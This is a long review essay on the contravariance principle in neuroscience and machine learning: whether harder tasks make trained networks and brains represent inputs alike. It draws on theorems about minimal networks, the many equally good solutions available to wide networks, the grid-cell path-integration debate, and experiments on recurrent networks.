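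At every layer, the sums that entered the softplus in one copy were close to a linear function of those in another. After the softplus, the linear match was much worse, especially in the middle layers, but it was good again at the next layer's sums. Thobani and colleagues called this alternating pattern "zippering".

The copies had learned related features even where the match was poor. When the researchers undid the softplus, applied a linear map and reapplied the softplus, they predicted one copy from another substantially better than with a linear map alone. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, a far more flexible method, did little better than this three-step method. Most of what the copies had in common was therefore a linear relation between their sums, which the softplus had obscured.

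Under Yamins and Nayebi's zippering theorem, two minimal networks that are weakly aligned at the last layer compared are, except in rare cases, strongly aligned at every earlier layer. Roughly, a network is minimal if it has no redundant units, so that its units can be told apart by what they compute. This excludes duplicate units, units whose output is unused, and certain pairs whose nonlinearities cancel. For example, if one ReLU receives *t* and another receives −*t*, subtracting the second output from the first gives *t* whether *t* is positive or negative, so the pair can pass on *t* unchanged.

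The proof works backwards one layer at a time. Because the last layers match, a weighted sum of A's units in the layer below must equal a weighted sum of B's as a function of the image. In a minimal network, each of those units leaves a mark on the function that no other unit in its layer leaves. For a ReLU the mark is a set of kinks, and for a softplus unit it is a pattern that appears when one extends the function to complex numbers. Since the two sums are equal, each mark in one must also occur in the other. Under further conditions, the mark determines the whole unit. The two layers then match one to one, and the same argument applies to the layer below.

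This result goes further than the first theorem because it extends agreement at one end of the networks to agreement throughout them. It also allows for networks of different depth, so a unit in a shallow network may have its partner in any of several neighbouring layers of a deeper one.

But the task's difficulty matters even less here than before. The measure *m* does not appear in the result, and two minimal networks that compute the same function must match just as fully whether the task is easy or hard. Yamins and Nayebi reply that difficulty and minimality together leave few possible solutions, because a hard task forces a network to use many of its units and minimality removes the rest.

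Making a task harder by setting a stricter pass mark can also make networks more alike. If two networks must each produce outputs within some distance of the same target, their outputs can differ by at most twice that distance. A stricter pass mark lowers this limit, and the theorem then implies that the earlier layers agree closely too. For minimal networks and tasks of this kind, this fills part of the gap in Cao and Yamins's argument.

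### How quickly the guarantee weakens

An approximate match at the last layer also carries backwards, but the error can grow at each step. Let *e* be the root-mean-square error at the last layer, taken over the whole pattern of activity, and let *L* be the most by which one step back can multiply it. In the ReLU version, after rescaling each unit's sum to a typical size of 1, the share of units *k* layers back that match with a score of at least *θ* is no lower than

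1 − *e*² × *L*²ᵏ / ((1 − *θ*)² × *d*)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. A unit that scores below 0.9 must add more than 0.1², or 0.01, to the total squared error, so the total limits how many units can score that low. With a final error of 0.5, an amplification of 1.5 per layer and layers of 512 units, the guarantee shrinks as follows.

| Layers back | Largest possible error | Units that could fail | Guaranteed share |
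|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 56 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 126 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 284 | 44% |
| 4 | 2.53 | all 512 | none |

Even these figures start from a very good match. If the last layer also has 512 units, each with a variance of 1, an error of 0.5 means that the linear map misses about 0.05% of the variance. The amplification of 1.5 is only illustrative and could be larger or smaller in real networks. AlexNet has eight layers, so with these numbers the theorem would guarantee nothing about its first half. The networks might still match there, because the bound describes the worst case and errors may grow more slowly.

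### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, need separate treatment. A transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from its first layer to its last. In each layer, an attention component moves information between parts of the input, such as words or image patches, and a small network of ordinary units then processes each part separately. Both components read the stream and add their results to it.

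Yamins and Nayebi find that, under conditions like those above, units inside the small networks should match one to one. Attention components consist of several "heads", and each head should match as a whole, in where it takes information from and what it passes on. A head's internal numbers need not match, because some changes to them cancel out.

The residual streams of two networks should match only up to a linear map. No activation function acts on the stream's individual numbers, so in an idealised transformer one could replace them with linear mixtures of one another and adjust the weights that read and write them, without changing the output. Real transformers usually rescale the stream before each component reads it. Yamins and Nayebi construct an example in which this rescaling lets a layer produce identical outputs in two networks even though no affine map relates the two sets of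 inputs. They argue that such cases require specially tuned weights.

### Tests on individual units

Whether single units matter is partly an empirical question. If a network or brain area used its units only to store a linear code, any rotation of the activity, which mixes the units together, would work equally well. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that brains and convolutional networks consistently favoured certain tunings over mixtures of them, in both vision and hearing, and that the networks' tunings were aligned with those in sensory cortex. The theorems would predict this and a purely linear account would not, although other explanations are possible, such as savings in wiring.

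*Bridging critical gaps in convergent learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared vision networks with one another, using both linear maps and one-to-one matching. Even with one-to-one matching, scores were clearly above chance and corresponding layers tended to match. The exception was vision transformers, which matched well under linear maps and rotations but showed little sign that their individual coordinates corresponded.

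Yamins and Nayebi reply that the researchers had tested the residual stream, where the theory predicts no such correspondence. This reply is fair because it follows from how a transformer works rather than from a special exemption. It also provides a clear test, since if the theory is right, the same comparison should find matching units inside the small networks.

A score above chance is still far from the nearly complete match that the zippering theorem describes, and the experiment that inspired the theorem did not find such a match. If every unit in one of the copies that Thobani and colleagues trained had a partner with the same sum in another copy, a linear map would work as well after the softplus as before, because equal sums give equal outputs. It worked much worse after the softplus in the middle layers. One-to-one matching predicted the other copy's activity even less well. Many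 units therefore had no close partner, even though the layers were nearly aligned in the weak sense.

Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop as a sign that each layer puts the information needed for the task into shared units, while the remaining activity varies from copy to copy until the next layer discards it. They may be right, but if so, the copies contain much activity that the task does not determine, and the theorem for fully minimal networks does not apply to them.

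### Whether real networks and brains meet the conditions

Minimality is the most demanding condition. Trained networks often keep working after engineers remove many of their units, which suggests redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi point out that the right comparison for *m* is the width of a layer, not the total number of weights, because a network can have far more weights than it needs even when it uses most of its units. They think *m*/*d* is often moderate or high in practice, mainly because larger language models trained on more data keep reaching lower losses, so the added capacity seems to help.

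This supports a high *m* when the permitted loss is the lowest the network can reach. It does not help if two networks only have to pass a fixed threshold, because widening their layers then raises *d* without changing *m*.

Exact duplicates are a minor problem, since one can merge them before comparing the networks. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem because if two units do almost the same thing, a network can shift weight from one to the other with almost no effect on its output. Two networks with nearly identical outputs may therefore differ greatly inside, which makes the amplification *L* in the approximate theorem very large.

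The exceptions that the theorem sets aside do exist. Yamins and Nayebi describe two small softplus networks, each with two inputs, two layers of two units and one output, that give the same answer to every input but have different units. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro found this example after several hours. It also suggested the definition of minimality for softplus networks and the proof of a key lemma, and Yamins and Nayebi checked all the proofs. A network of this shape has 15 adjustable numbers, but the example leaves at most 12 of them free, because one weight must be exactly −1 and two must be exactly 0. Weights picked at random would never meet these conditions exactly.

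Training, however, does not pick weights at random, and some training methods are designed to push weights to exactly zero. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptional networks, but they acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. Their proof that the exceptions are rare also assumes that each relevant family contains at least one network that meets the conditions.

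For ReLUs, they need a further assumption: that all of a unit's kinks match those of a single unit in the other network, rather than being divided among several units. They show that such divisions are rare under similar conditions, but say they may not fully understand how best to treat the ReLU case. Other research on equivalent networks with different internal representations is relevant to how much these exceptions matter.

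The condition on the last layer may be harder to meet than it sounds, because two networks can both label a photograph "cat" while one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "truck" second. Across many photographs, there may be no linear map between their outputs, and two networks with equal accuracy may not even make the same mistakes. A task that required exact probabilities for every category would come much closer to fixing the last layer than one that required only a certain accuracy on the labels.

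All these difficulties apply to brains. Thobani and colleagues compare a unit's sum to the average voltage change that a neuron's inputs produce, and its output to the neuron's firing rate. The theorems concern sums, but most recordings capture only firing rates. Neurons also fire in discrete spikes and receive feedback from later areas. Yamins and Nayebi expect their approach to extend to several other kinds of artificial unit and to networks with feedback, but for some of these they only sketch how a proof might go.

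Two human brains cannot match neuron for neuron, since the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between people by a factor of two. The theorems allow for different numbers of units if the extra ones are redundant. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are close to minimal because redundant neurons would waste energy. But neurons are noisy, and a brain can reduce the noise by averaging several neurons with similar tuning, so evolution may also have favored some redundancy.

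The match between networks and IT cortex is also much too loose for the approximate theorem to give a guarantee here. Suppose one treats IT as the last layer and tries to infer a match in V4, assuming that units have equal variance, layers have equal width and errors are not amplified. With a required score of 0.9, the guarantee disappears once the linear map misses 1% of the variance. The 2014 networks of Yamins and colleagues missed more than half of the variance in IT neurons. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, provided that brains are minimal and learning avoids the exceptional cases. They say the field should now measure the difficulty of real tasks and the redundancy of real networks and brains.

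## The case that one task can be solved in many ways

Yamins and Nayebi's strongest results assume networks without redundant units. Without a condition like this, two networks can give the same output for every input and still represent those inputs very differently. Networks that merely perform the same task can differ even more, because a task rarely specifies the right output for every possible input.

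### Same outputs, different geometry

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out for networks simple enough to describe completely. The networks are linear, so each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, even when that sum is negative. If *W*₁ is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and *W*₂ is the matrix of weights out of it, an input *x* produces hidden activity *h* = *W*₁*x* and output *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

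Suppose we replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The output stays the same for every input because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*, so *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. But the hidden activity changes from *h* to *Qh*.

Suppose each picture reaches the network as two numbers, (4, 0) for a cat, (4, 1) for a dog and (0, 0) for a truck, and the network has to output the same two numbers. The simplest solution copies them into two hidden units and then copies them to the output. In the hidden layer, the cat is then 1 away from the dog and 4 away from the truck. Now suppose *Q* divides the first unit's activity by 4 and multiplies the second's by 8, and the output weights reverse both changes. The hidden patterns become (1, 0), (1, 8) and (0, 0), so the cat is now 8 away from the dog and 1 away from the truck. RSA would show that the cat is most similar to the dog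 in the first network and to the truck in the second, although the two networks' outputs are identical.

The two hidden layers are still weakly aligned, so linear predictivity would not detect the change. They stop being weakly aligned if one network also carries information that the task does not need. For example, the input could include a third number for the picture's brightness, and the second network could have a third hidden unit that copies this number but has an output weight of zero. No weighted sum of the first network's two units can reproduce that third unit.

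Braun and colleagues simulated such cases by moving networks at random among equally good solutions, then using regression to predict one hidden layer from another. On average, the predictions were only slightly better between two networks that computed the same function than between two that computed different functions. The kind of solution mattered more, because layers that carried irrelevant information predicted other layers well, while layers without it predicted them poorly.

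The hidden layer's activity can take almost any shape. For a network that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the items' hidden patterns form the outline of an elephant. They also adjusted the weights of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs that recognised handwritten digits. Its hidden activity for 1,024 training images then looked like a picture of two elephants, but the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

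### What makes the geometry unique again

Ordinary training does not produce elephants, so something must favour more orderly solutions. In linear networks, at least, accuracy on new examples cannot explain this preference, because it depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, which inserting *Q* leaves unchanged. Robustness to input noise depends on the same product, so it cannot explain the preference either.

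Braun and colleagues prove that the distances between hidden patterns are unique when the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible. In the copying network, that sum is 4, the lowest of any solution. The version that puts the cat next to the truck has a sum of about 80. Requiring the network to tolerate random errors in its weights also gives a unique geometry, though not always the same one. An error in an output weight is multiplied by the activity of the hidden unit that the weight connects to the output. If the dog produces an activity of 8 in that unit, an error of 0.1 shifts the output by 0.8, compared with 0.1 in the copying network.

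Even under these conditions, the hidden patterns can still be rotated. The conditions therefore do not determine the individual units of a linear network, because those units have no kinks in their activation functions that could be used to identify them.

Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may resemble each other partly because both favour solutions that tolerate errors in their connections. This is plausible, but the resemblance would then depend on how the systems learn and what they are made of, as well as on the task. Braun and colleagues describe this tendency as an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others), not as a general principle.

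### Wider networks have more freedom

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It shows that a large class of weight changes that preserve the output affect the hidden layer in only three ways: they add units whose effects cancel out or never reach the output, duplicate units, or rescale them. All three can change an RSA score.

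A wider layer leaves more room for such changes. For ReLU networks that compute one fixed function, the range of possible RSA scores against a given brain area grows with width up to a limit, which is the same for every function. If each image has more pixels than there are images in the set, as is usual, scores at the limit can normally come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For a set of 92 images, 4,185 units beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit. An engineer could therefore give such a network a score near 1 or −1 against IT cortex without changing its outputs.

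Small networks can also solve the same task in different ways. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden ReLUs on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two switches is on. Training from different random weights produced six solutions in two families, and the representations of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other.

Two networks written by hand show how the same task can be solved in different ways. The variables *a* and *b* are 1 when their switches are on and 0 when they are off.

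| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | max(0, *a* − *b*) | max(0, *a* + *b*) |
| Second hidden unit | max(0, *b* − *a*) | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) |
| Output | first + second | first − 2 × second |
| Inputs with the same hidden pattern | both off, both on | only *a* on, only *b* on |

Both networks output 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, and neither could do it with fewer units, but they group the inputs differently. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems do not cover the pair, because four isolated inputs do not reveal where the kinks are. If dimmers replace the switches and both are set to one half, Network 1 outputs 0 and Network 2 outputs 1. A task that specified the right output for every dimmer setting would therefore rule out at least one of the networks. This is how Cao and Yamins intended contravariance to work, though the easy version of the task also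 shows that correct answers on a finite list of inputs may reveal little about a network.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) generalises the point. As a task becomes more detailed, two representations that are equally useful for it must have more in common. If the task is to reconstruct the whole input, neither representation can discard anything. For any less detailed task, each may discard different irrelevant details. The result concerns what information is available for use, so it need not determine how far apart each representation places the cat and the truck.

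### Whether the two sides disagree

Theiss and colleagues conclude that contravariance does not necessarily hold for networks with more units than the task requires, unless something else constrains the networks. They add that engineers tend to build larger models for more complex tasks, so the number of solutions may not fall as tasks get harder.

Yamins and Nayebi accept the underlying mathematics and use it in their paper. They split a network's table of similarities into a core that reflects the task and a remainder produced by duplicated, rescaled or irrelevant units. Their theorems hold for the core, but the remainder can largely determine an ordinary RSA score, so they propose removing the remainder before comparing two systems.

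The two sets of theorems are compatible because they describe different networks. Theiss and colleagues show what is possible when a network has more units than it needs, while Yamins and Nayebi show what must be true when it has no spare units. The conditions that restore uniqueness also differ. A ReLU network with no redundant units can still have much larger activity in some units than in others, which affects RSA. A network with the smallest possible weights can still contain duplicate units, provided that they together do the work of a single unit.

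The disagreement is about which description fits trained networks and brains. Braun and colleagues got orderly representations when they trained a digit network from small initial weights, and they needed a separate optimisation procedure to make the elephants. The existence of strange solutions is therefore weak evidence that training finds them. But the orderly result also depended on how they trained the network, so a defender of contravariance cannot attribute all of it to the difficulty of recognising digits.

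### The dispute over grid cells

Research on grid cells provides evidence about the solutions that training finds. As a rat moves around a room, each grid cell in its medial entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice. The cells belong to a handful of modules. Lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. The spacing changes by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

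Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Starting in 2018, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. If the task alone could produce such a peculiar pattern, this would be some of the best evidence for contravariance.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal moving around a square arena 2.2 metres across. Each network received the animal's starting position and its velocity at each moment, and had to output the animal's current position. The researchers varied the architecture, the activation function, the training algorithm and the format of the output. They counted a network as successful if its position error was below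 10 centimetres. Their test for grid cells was lenient, counting a network as possibly having them if at least one hidden unit scored above a threshold for lattice-like firing.

Most of the networks learned path integration, but few developed anything like a grid cell. Whether they did depended crucially on the output format. Networks that reported ordinary coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop grids. Grids also did not develop in networks whose output units each had to be active around one location, with activity falling off smoothly in every direction. Such units resemble place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when the animal is at particular places.

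Grids did appear when each output unit also had to be suppressed in a ring around its location. Real place cells show no such ring, and adding one did not improve path integration. The ring's exact form also mattered. In one search with a closely related target, only one of 1,086 runs matched the best target's grid scores, and two others with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

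The grids also lacked important properties of the biological ones. Almost every network formed one module instead of several, and the spacing depended on the width the programmer chose for the output units. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, with varied sizes and several firing locations per cell, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells. They concluded that path integration is "not a sufficiently constraining task".

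These numbers do not measure how common grid cells are among all possible solutions, because the researchers chose which settings to try. But they focused on settings that had already produced grids, which should have favoured the opposing view.

### Deriving grids from a task and constraints

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) give the main defence in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They trained three quite different architectures and found the same progression in each. Broad output targets without a suppressive ring produced square lattices, and adding the ring produced irregular patterns. When they also prevented the hidden units (or, in one architecture, the connections) from being negative, regular triangular lattices appeared.

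According to their theory, this happens because the ring makes patterns with one particular spacing especially useful for producing the output. Adding waves that run across the floor in different directions can produce such patterns. If firing rates cannot be negative, the best combination uses three waves at 60-degree angles, and their sum is a triangular lattice. Agreement across three architectures suggests that the grids are not an accident of one network's design.

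The theory does not show that path integration causes grids, because one of the three architectures does not perform path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) emphasize this point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, arguing that the theory explains how targets with a suitable spatial pattern produce grids, with or without a velocity signal. I think they are right. The theory explains the lattice well, but mostly through the targets.

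The two groups also disagree about how robust the result is. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group replied that grids survive changes in the width of the targets, but tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids were highly sensitive to them. Sorscher's group also released code that produced square lattices from targets without a ring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices vanished when they reduced dropout, a training method that randomly silences units, although path integration was unaffected.

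Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, are more conciliatory. They point out that a need for finely tuned settings is not a decisive objection, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the unrealistic targets a more serious problem, but they still think path integration is essential, because it explains why a module consists of shifted copies of one lattice.

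Suppose an animal takes one step north. If each cell fired at only one place, the active cell and the step would determine which cell should fire next, but the brain would need a cell for every place. If each cell fired at several unrelated places, the brain would need fewer cells but would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. Shifted lattices avoid both problems. Within a module, the same step always moves the activity from a given cell to the same neighbour, wherever the animal is. Several modules together can distinguish many more places than one could.

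Dorrell and Whittington conclude that theories produce several realistic modules when they combine path integration, a precise code for position that later circuits may read nonlinearly, and biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates. Some features remain unexplained, including why certain cells combine a grid with a preferred direction of movement.

This partly supports contravariance. By Cao and Yamins's definition, path integration with a precise code over a large area is a harder task than path integration alone, and the solutions seem to become more like the brain's. But limits on firing rates constrain how a network works rather than how well it must perform. Theorists also knew what grid cells looked like when they chose these requirements. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete doubt that training networks on path integration would have led anyone to predict grid cells if they hadn't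 already been discovered.

The comparison with object recognition has limits, because the category labels in ImageNet contain no hidden template of IT neurons. But the grid-cell work shows that a brain-like result can come from a technical choice that looks incidental. It also gives a reason to distinguish populations from single cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete expect any system that finds ripe apples in photographs to represent round red objects somehow, but they see many ways to spread that representation over neurons. They would expect individual units to match only if the task's demands outweighed everything else about the system, which Yamins and Nayebi think can happen when the task is hard.

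### Good predictions from the wrong features

Networks trained on path integration had also predicted recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice about as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, because their own networks of the same kind had few grid cells and only one module. They suggested that the networks predicted well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which gives a regression more signals to combine when fitting the recordings. In a preliminary comparison, networks with higher-dimensional activity did predict the recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues report in their reply that other groups then found a similar relationship in monkey vision and human hearing.

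Yamins and Nayebi answer that dimensionality alone cannot explain why early network layers best predict early brain areas and later layers best predict later ones. This is a good answer to the claim that any sufficiently rich set of features would predict brain activity, but it doesn't establish whether the network and the brain use the same features or merely correlated ones.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raise this objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). Suppose one system recognises animals by their outlines and another by the texture of their skin. In ordinary photographs, elephants have both an elephant's outline and an elephant's skin, so the two systems would give the same labels, and each might predict the other's internal activity well. But they would give different labels to a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Rust and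 Movshon raised the same concern about natural images.

According to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Bowers and colleagues want researchers to vary one feature at a time and see whether networks and people respond in the same way. They argue that researchers have not tested networks enough in this way against the findings of cognitive science.

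A hard enough task would eliminate the system that relies on texture, as a supporter of contravariance can reply, but only if the task includes images in which texture is misleading. Sorting ordinary photographs into a thousand categories can be difficult in many other ways, and both systems could still solve it. A supporter can also fairly reply that one network's failure counts against that network, not against every network trained on a task, but then one network's success cannot vindicate the whole approach either.

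Passing a controlled test does not prove that a network solves a task the way people do. The study of confidence and accuracy varied the energy of the stimulus and found that people and convolutional networks behaved in the same way. The manipulation seemed to work through the same process in both, by increasing the signal and its variability. But the study acknowledges that this similarity may come from the stimulus itself rather than from a mechanism that people and networks share.

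*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* welcomes the scepticism of Bowers and colleagues and proposes another test of whether a model is human-like. It also cites research on colour illusions and on how different two images look to people. This research casts doubt on explanations of human vision that consider its goal but not the architecture.

Before researchers can use such failures to judge the principle, they need to agree on which human abilities a model should reproduce. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that researchers often do not know this, and so do not know what would falsify a model. An illusion, for example, might be an accident of human biology or a consequence of solving the task well, and contravariance predicts that a network will share it only in the second case.

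## Whether harder tasks make trained networks more alike

Researchers can test the contravariance principle without brain data by training some networks on an easy version of a task and others on a harder version, then measuring how much the networks within each group differ. Earlier studies had measured how much networks differ when the task stays the same.

### Many solutions to one task

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten categories. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached about 85% accuracy. In RSA on 1,000 test images, the first layer's representation was nearly the same in every copy. By the last layer, the distance tables of two copies shared only 44% of their variance on average (a correlation of about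 0.66). The figure was 71% for a second architecture. For AlexNet, trained on the thousand ImageNet categories, it was 62% in the most variable layer. Because the architectures differ, comparing these figures does not show whether task difficulty affects similarity.

The copies represented categories in mostly similar ways but differed in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activity within each category before comparing copies, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Two copies might both place cats nearer to dogs than to trucks, but differ in which cats they place near each other. Training rewards a network for separating the categories but does not constrain how it arranges the images within each one.

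The copies also became less alike during training, as their accuracy rose. This looks like the reverse of contravariance, since requiring higher accuracy makes a task harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, but barely trained copies can agree without having solved much. Their filters are still close to random, and different sets of random filters all tend to preserve which images look alike. A fairer comparison would use fully trained networks at every level of difficulty.

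Other studies used recurrent networks, in which each unit receives the network's own activity from the previous moment as well as new input, so the network can carry information through time. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size and random seed. They compared pairs of networks with SVCCA, which reduces each network's activity to its main dimensions and then finds weighted sums of these that correlate across the two networks. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. A trained network could be more similar to an untrained one of the same type than to a trained one of another type.

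The networks were more alike in how their activity changed over time. In one task, they had to remember three two-valued signals, which have eight possible combinations. The typical network stored each combination as a stable fixed point, a pattern of activity that persists until new input arrives and to which nearby patterns return. Unstable points between them routed the activity from one memory to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the map of points and routes was very similar across architectures, although they excluded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points.

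In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak found more variety. They trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network receives a "ready" pulse and later a "set" pulse, then must produce a "go" pulse after the same interval. Some networks in effect started a countdown at the first pulse, and the second pulse moved them back to an earlier point in that countdown. Others used separate paths for the two intervals. Both kinds did well on the intervals they had trained on. But when the researchers made the first interval much longer, a countdown network could produce its "go" pulse before "set" arrived, while another network cycled as it waited.

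Turner and colleagues could sort the 400 networks for each task into a handful of types. They attributed the difference from the earlier study to their choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs. They also recognized that a complex task might make networks less alike by permitting more algorithms, or more alike by imposing more constraints.

### 3,400 recurrent networks

The most direct test of which effect is stronger is *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, which Ann Huang, Satpreet Singh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 in each of 68 conditions, from different random starting weights. The standard network had 128 units.

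In the flip-flop task, a network had to remember the latest nonzero signal on each of several channels. In delayed discrimination, it received two pulses separated by a delay and had to report which was larger. In sine-wave generation, it had to produce an oscillation whose frequency was set by a constant input. The fourth task was path integration, which the grid-cell studies also used.

Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels, for example by taking the flip-flop task from 3 channels to 32 and path integration from two dimensions to three. In delayed discrimination, they also tried lengthening the delay and, separately, requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. They stopped training each network soon after its error fell below a threshold fixed for each task, so the networks in each comparison performed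 about equally well.

They then measured how much the 50 networks in a condition differed in three respects.

To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. This detects whether some networks perform much better than others on the longer trials, but it would count two networks as alike if they failed equally badly in different ways.

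To compare dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next pattern of activity from recent ones. They rotated one network's rule to match another's as closely as possible, measured the remaining difference, and averaged this over all 1,225 pairs.

For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent connections after reordering the units to give the best match.

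In all four tasks, increasing the difficulty made the networks' dynamics and their behaviour on longer trials more alike, but made their weights less alike. The longer delay and the added objective had the same effects. The results for dynamics and weights also held in networks that predicted a chaotic system and, in a smaller test, in a different recurrent architecture.

Huang and colleagues checked their measure of dynamics by comparing two samples of activity from the same network. Distances between separately trained networks were about ten times larger on average, so the networks remained clearly distinguishable. But the distance between samples from the same network was also smaller on the hardest version of each task than on the easiest, falling from about 0.012 to 0.008 in the flip-flop task. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore come from the measure, though the researchers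 kept its settings fixed within each task to limit this.

### How weights can diverge while dynamics converge

A small example shows how a harder task can make networks' outputs more alike while moving their weights further apart. Suppose a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, and an easy task requires only that the product be positive. One network starts with weights of 0.5 and 1, and another with −1 and −2. Both pass, with products of 0.5 and 2, and their weights are about 3.4 apart. If a harder task requires a product of 16, training moves the first network to roughly 4 and 4, and the second to roughly −4 and −4. The products now agree, but the weights are about 11 apart.

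The recurrent networks can have different weights but produce the same output. Their activation function treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, so the output stays the same if a unit's constant and all the connections between the unit and the rest of the network reverse sign. The weight measure allows for reordered units but not for reversed signs, so it treats such networks as different. Huang and colleagues also found that weights moved further from their starting values on harder tasks, which allows these differences to be larger. They also suspect that the solutions to hard tasks lie further apart.

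Cao and Yamins described the principle partly in terms of successful parameter settings, so the weight result counts against a literal reading of it. This matters little for their purpose of explaining similar neural activity.

The result is also consistent with the idea that harder tasks eliminate solutions. The easy version may have solutions that are very far apart, but training stops as soon as it reaches a good one, often near the starting weights. The experiment measures variety only among the solutions that training finds, so it is evidence about Yamins and DiCarlo's more modest claim, which concerns solutions that a network can efficiently learn.

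### Feature learning, width and penalties

Some networks solve a task by combining their initial random features, which training barely changes. Others change the features themselves during training, which is called feature learning. Huang and colleagues controlled the amount of feature learning by scaling down a network's output and adjusting the learning rate, so that the network had to change more internally to produce the same answer. They also varied the network's width and added penalties that pushed many weights to zero or reduced the recurrent connections to a few dominant patterns.

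| What increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Width, with feature learning held fixed | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties on the weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks also led to more feature learning, which by itself makes dynamics more alike. Difficulty may therefore make dynamics more alike partly by moving networks away from their random features. But it must also have another effect, because it made behaviour on longer trials less variable, while feature learning made it more variable. In three of the four tasks, strong feature learning also raised the average error on longer trials, which suggests that the networks had overfitted the training trials. Feature learning can therefore make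 networks' dynamics more similar on familiar inputs while making their behaviour differ more on unfamiliar ones.

The result for width conflicts with Cao and Yamins's advice to use small networks. Theiss and colleagues proved that wider networks have more freedom to differ, but the trained networks evidently did not differ more as a result. Huang and colleagues obtained this result consistently only when they held feature learning fixed. When they widened networks on the flip-flop task without this control, the widest ones relied more on their random features and their dynamics became less alike. The effect of the penalties fits Yamins and Nayebi's theorems better, since penalties remove parts of a network that the task does not need.

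### Static representations did not follow

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using SVCCA. The average distance between networks showed no uniform trend as the tasks became harder, or as feature learning, width or the penalties changed.

They attribute this to SVCCA ignoring the order of a network's states. It treats the activity at each moment as a separate sample, so shuffling the moments in the same way for both networks would not change the score. But a recurrent network computes by moving from one state to the next. Two networks could store the same eight memories and switch between them by the same routes, but arrange the memories along differently curved surfaces that no linear map could align. Maheswaranathan's group had already found that networks can share dynamics while differing in geometry.

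This explanation is reasonable for recurrent networks, but it limits how much the experiment can support the original argument about vision. The evidence for vision usually comes from linear predictivity and RSA, which, like SVCCA, generally ignore how one state leads to the next. Huang and colleagues expect SVCCA to be more useful for networks without recurrent connections, but they did not test whether harder tasks make the representations in such networks more alike.

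### Whether more channels make a task harder

By Cao and Yamins's definition, remembering eight signals is harder than remembering three if every network that can do the first can also do the second. That condition nearly holds, because a network that remembers eight signals can be used for three by leaving five channels silent and ignoring their outputs. It doesn't strictly hold, because the pass mark applies to the average error over all channels. A network with an average squared error of 0.001 over eight channels could have an error of almost 0.0027 on three of them, if it made all its mistakes on those three. Long silence on five channels would also be unlike anything in the network's training.

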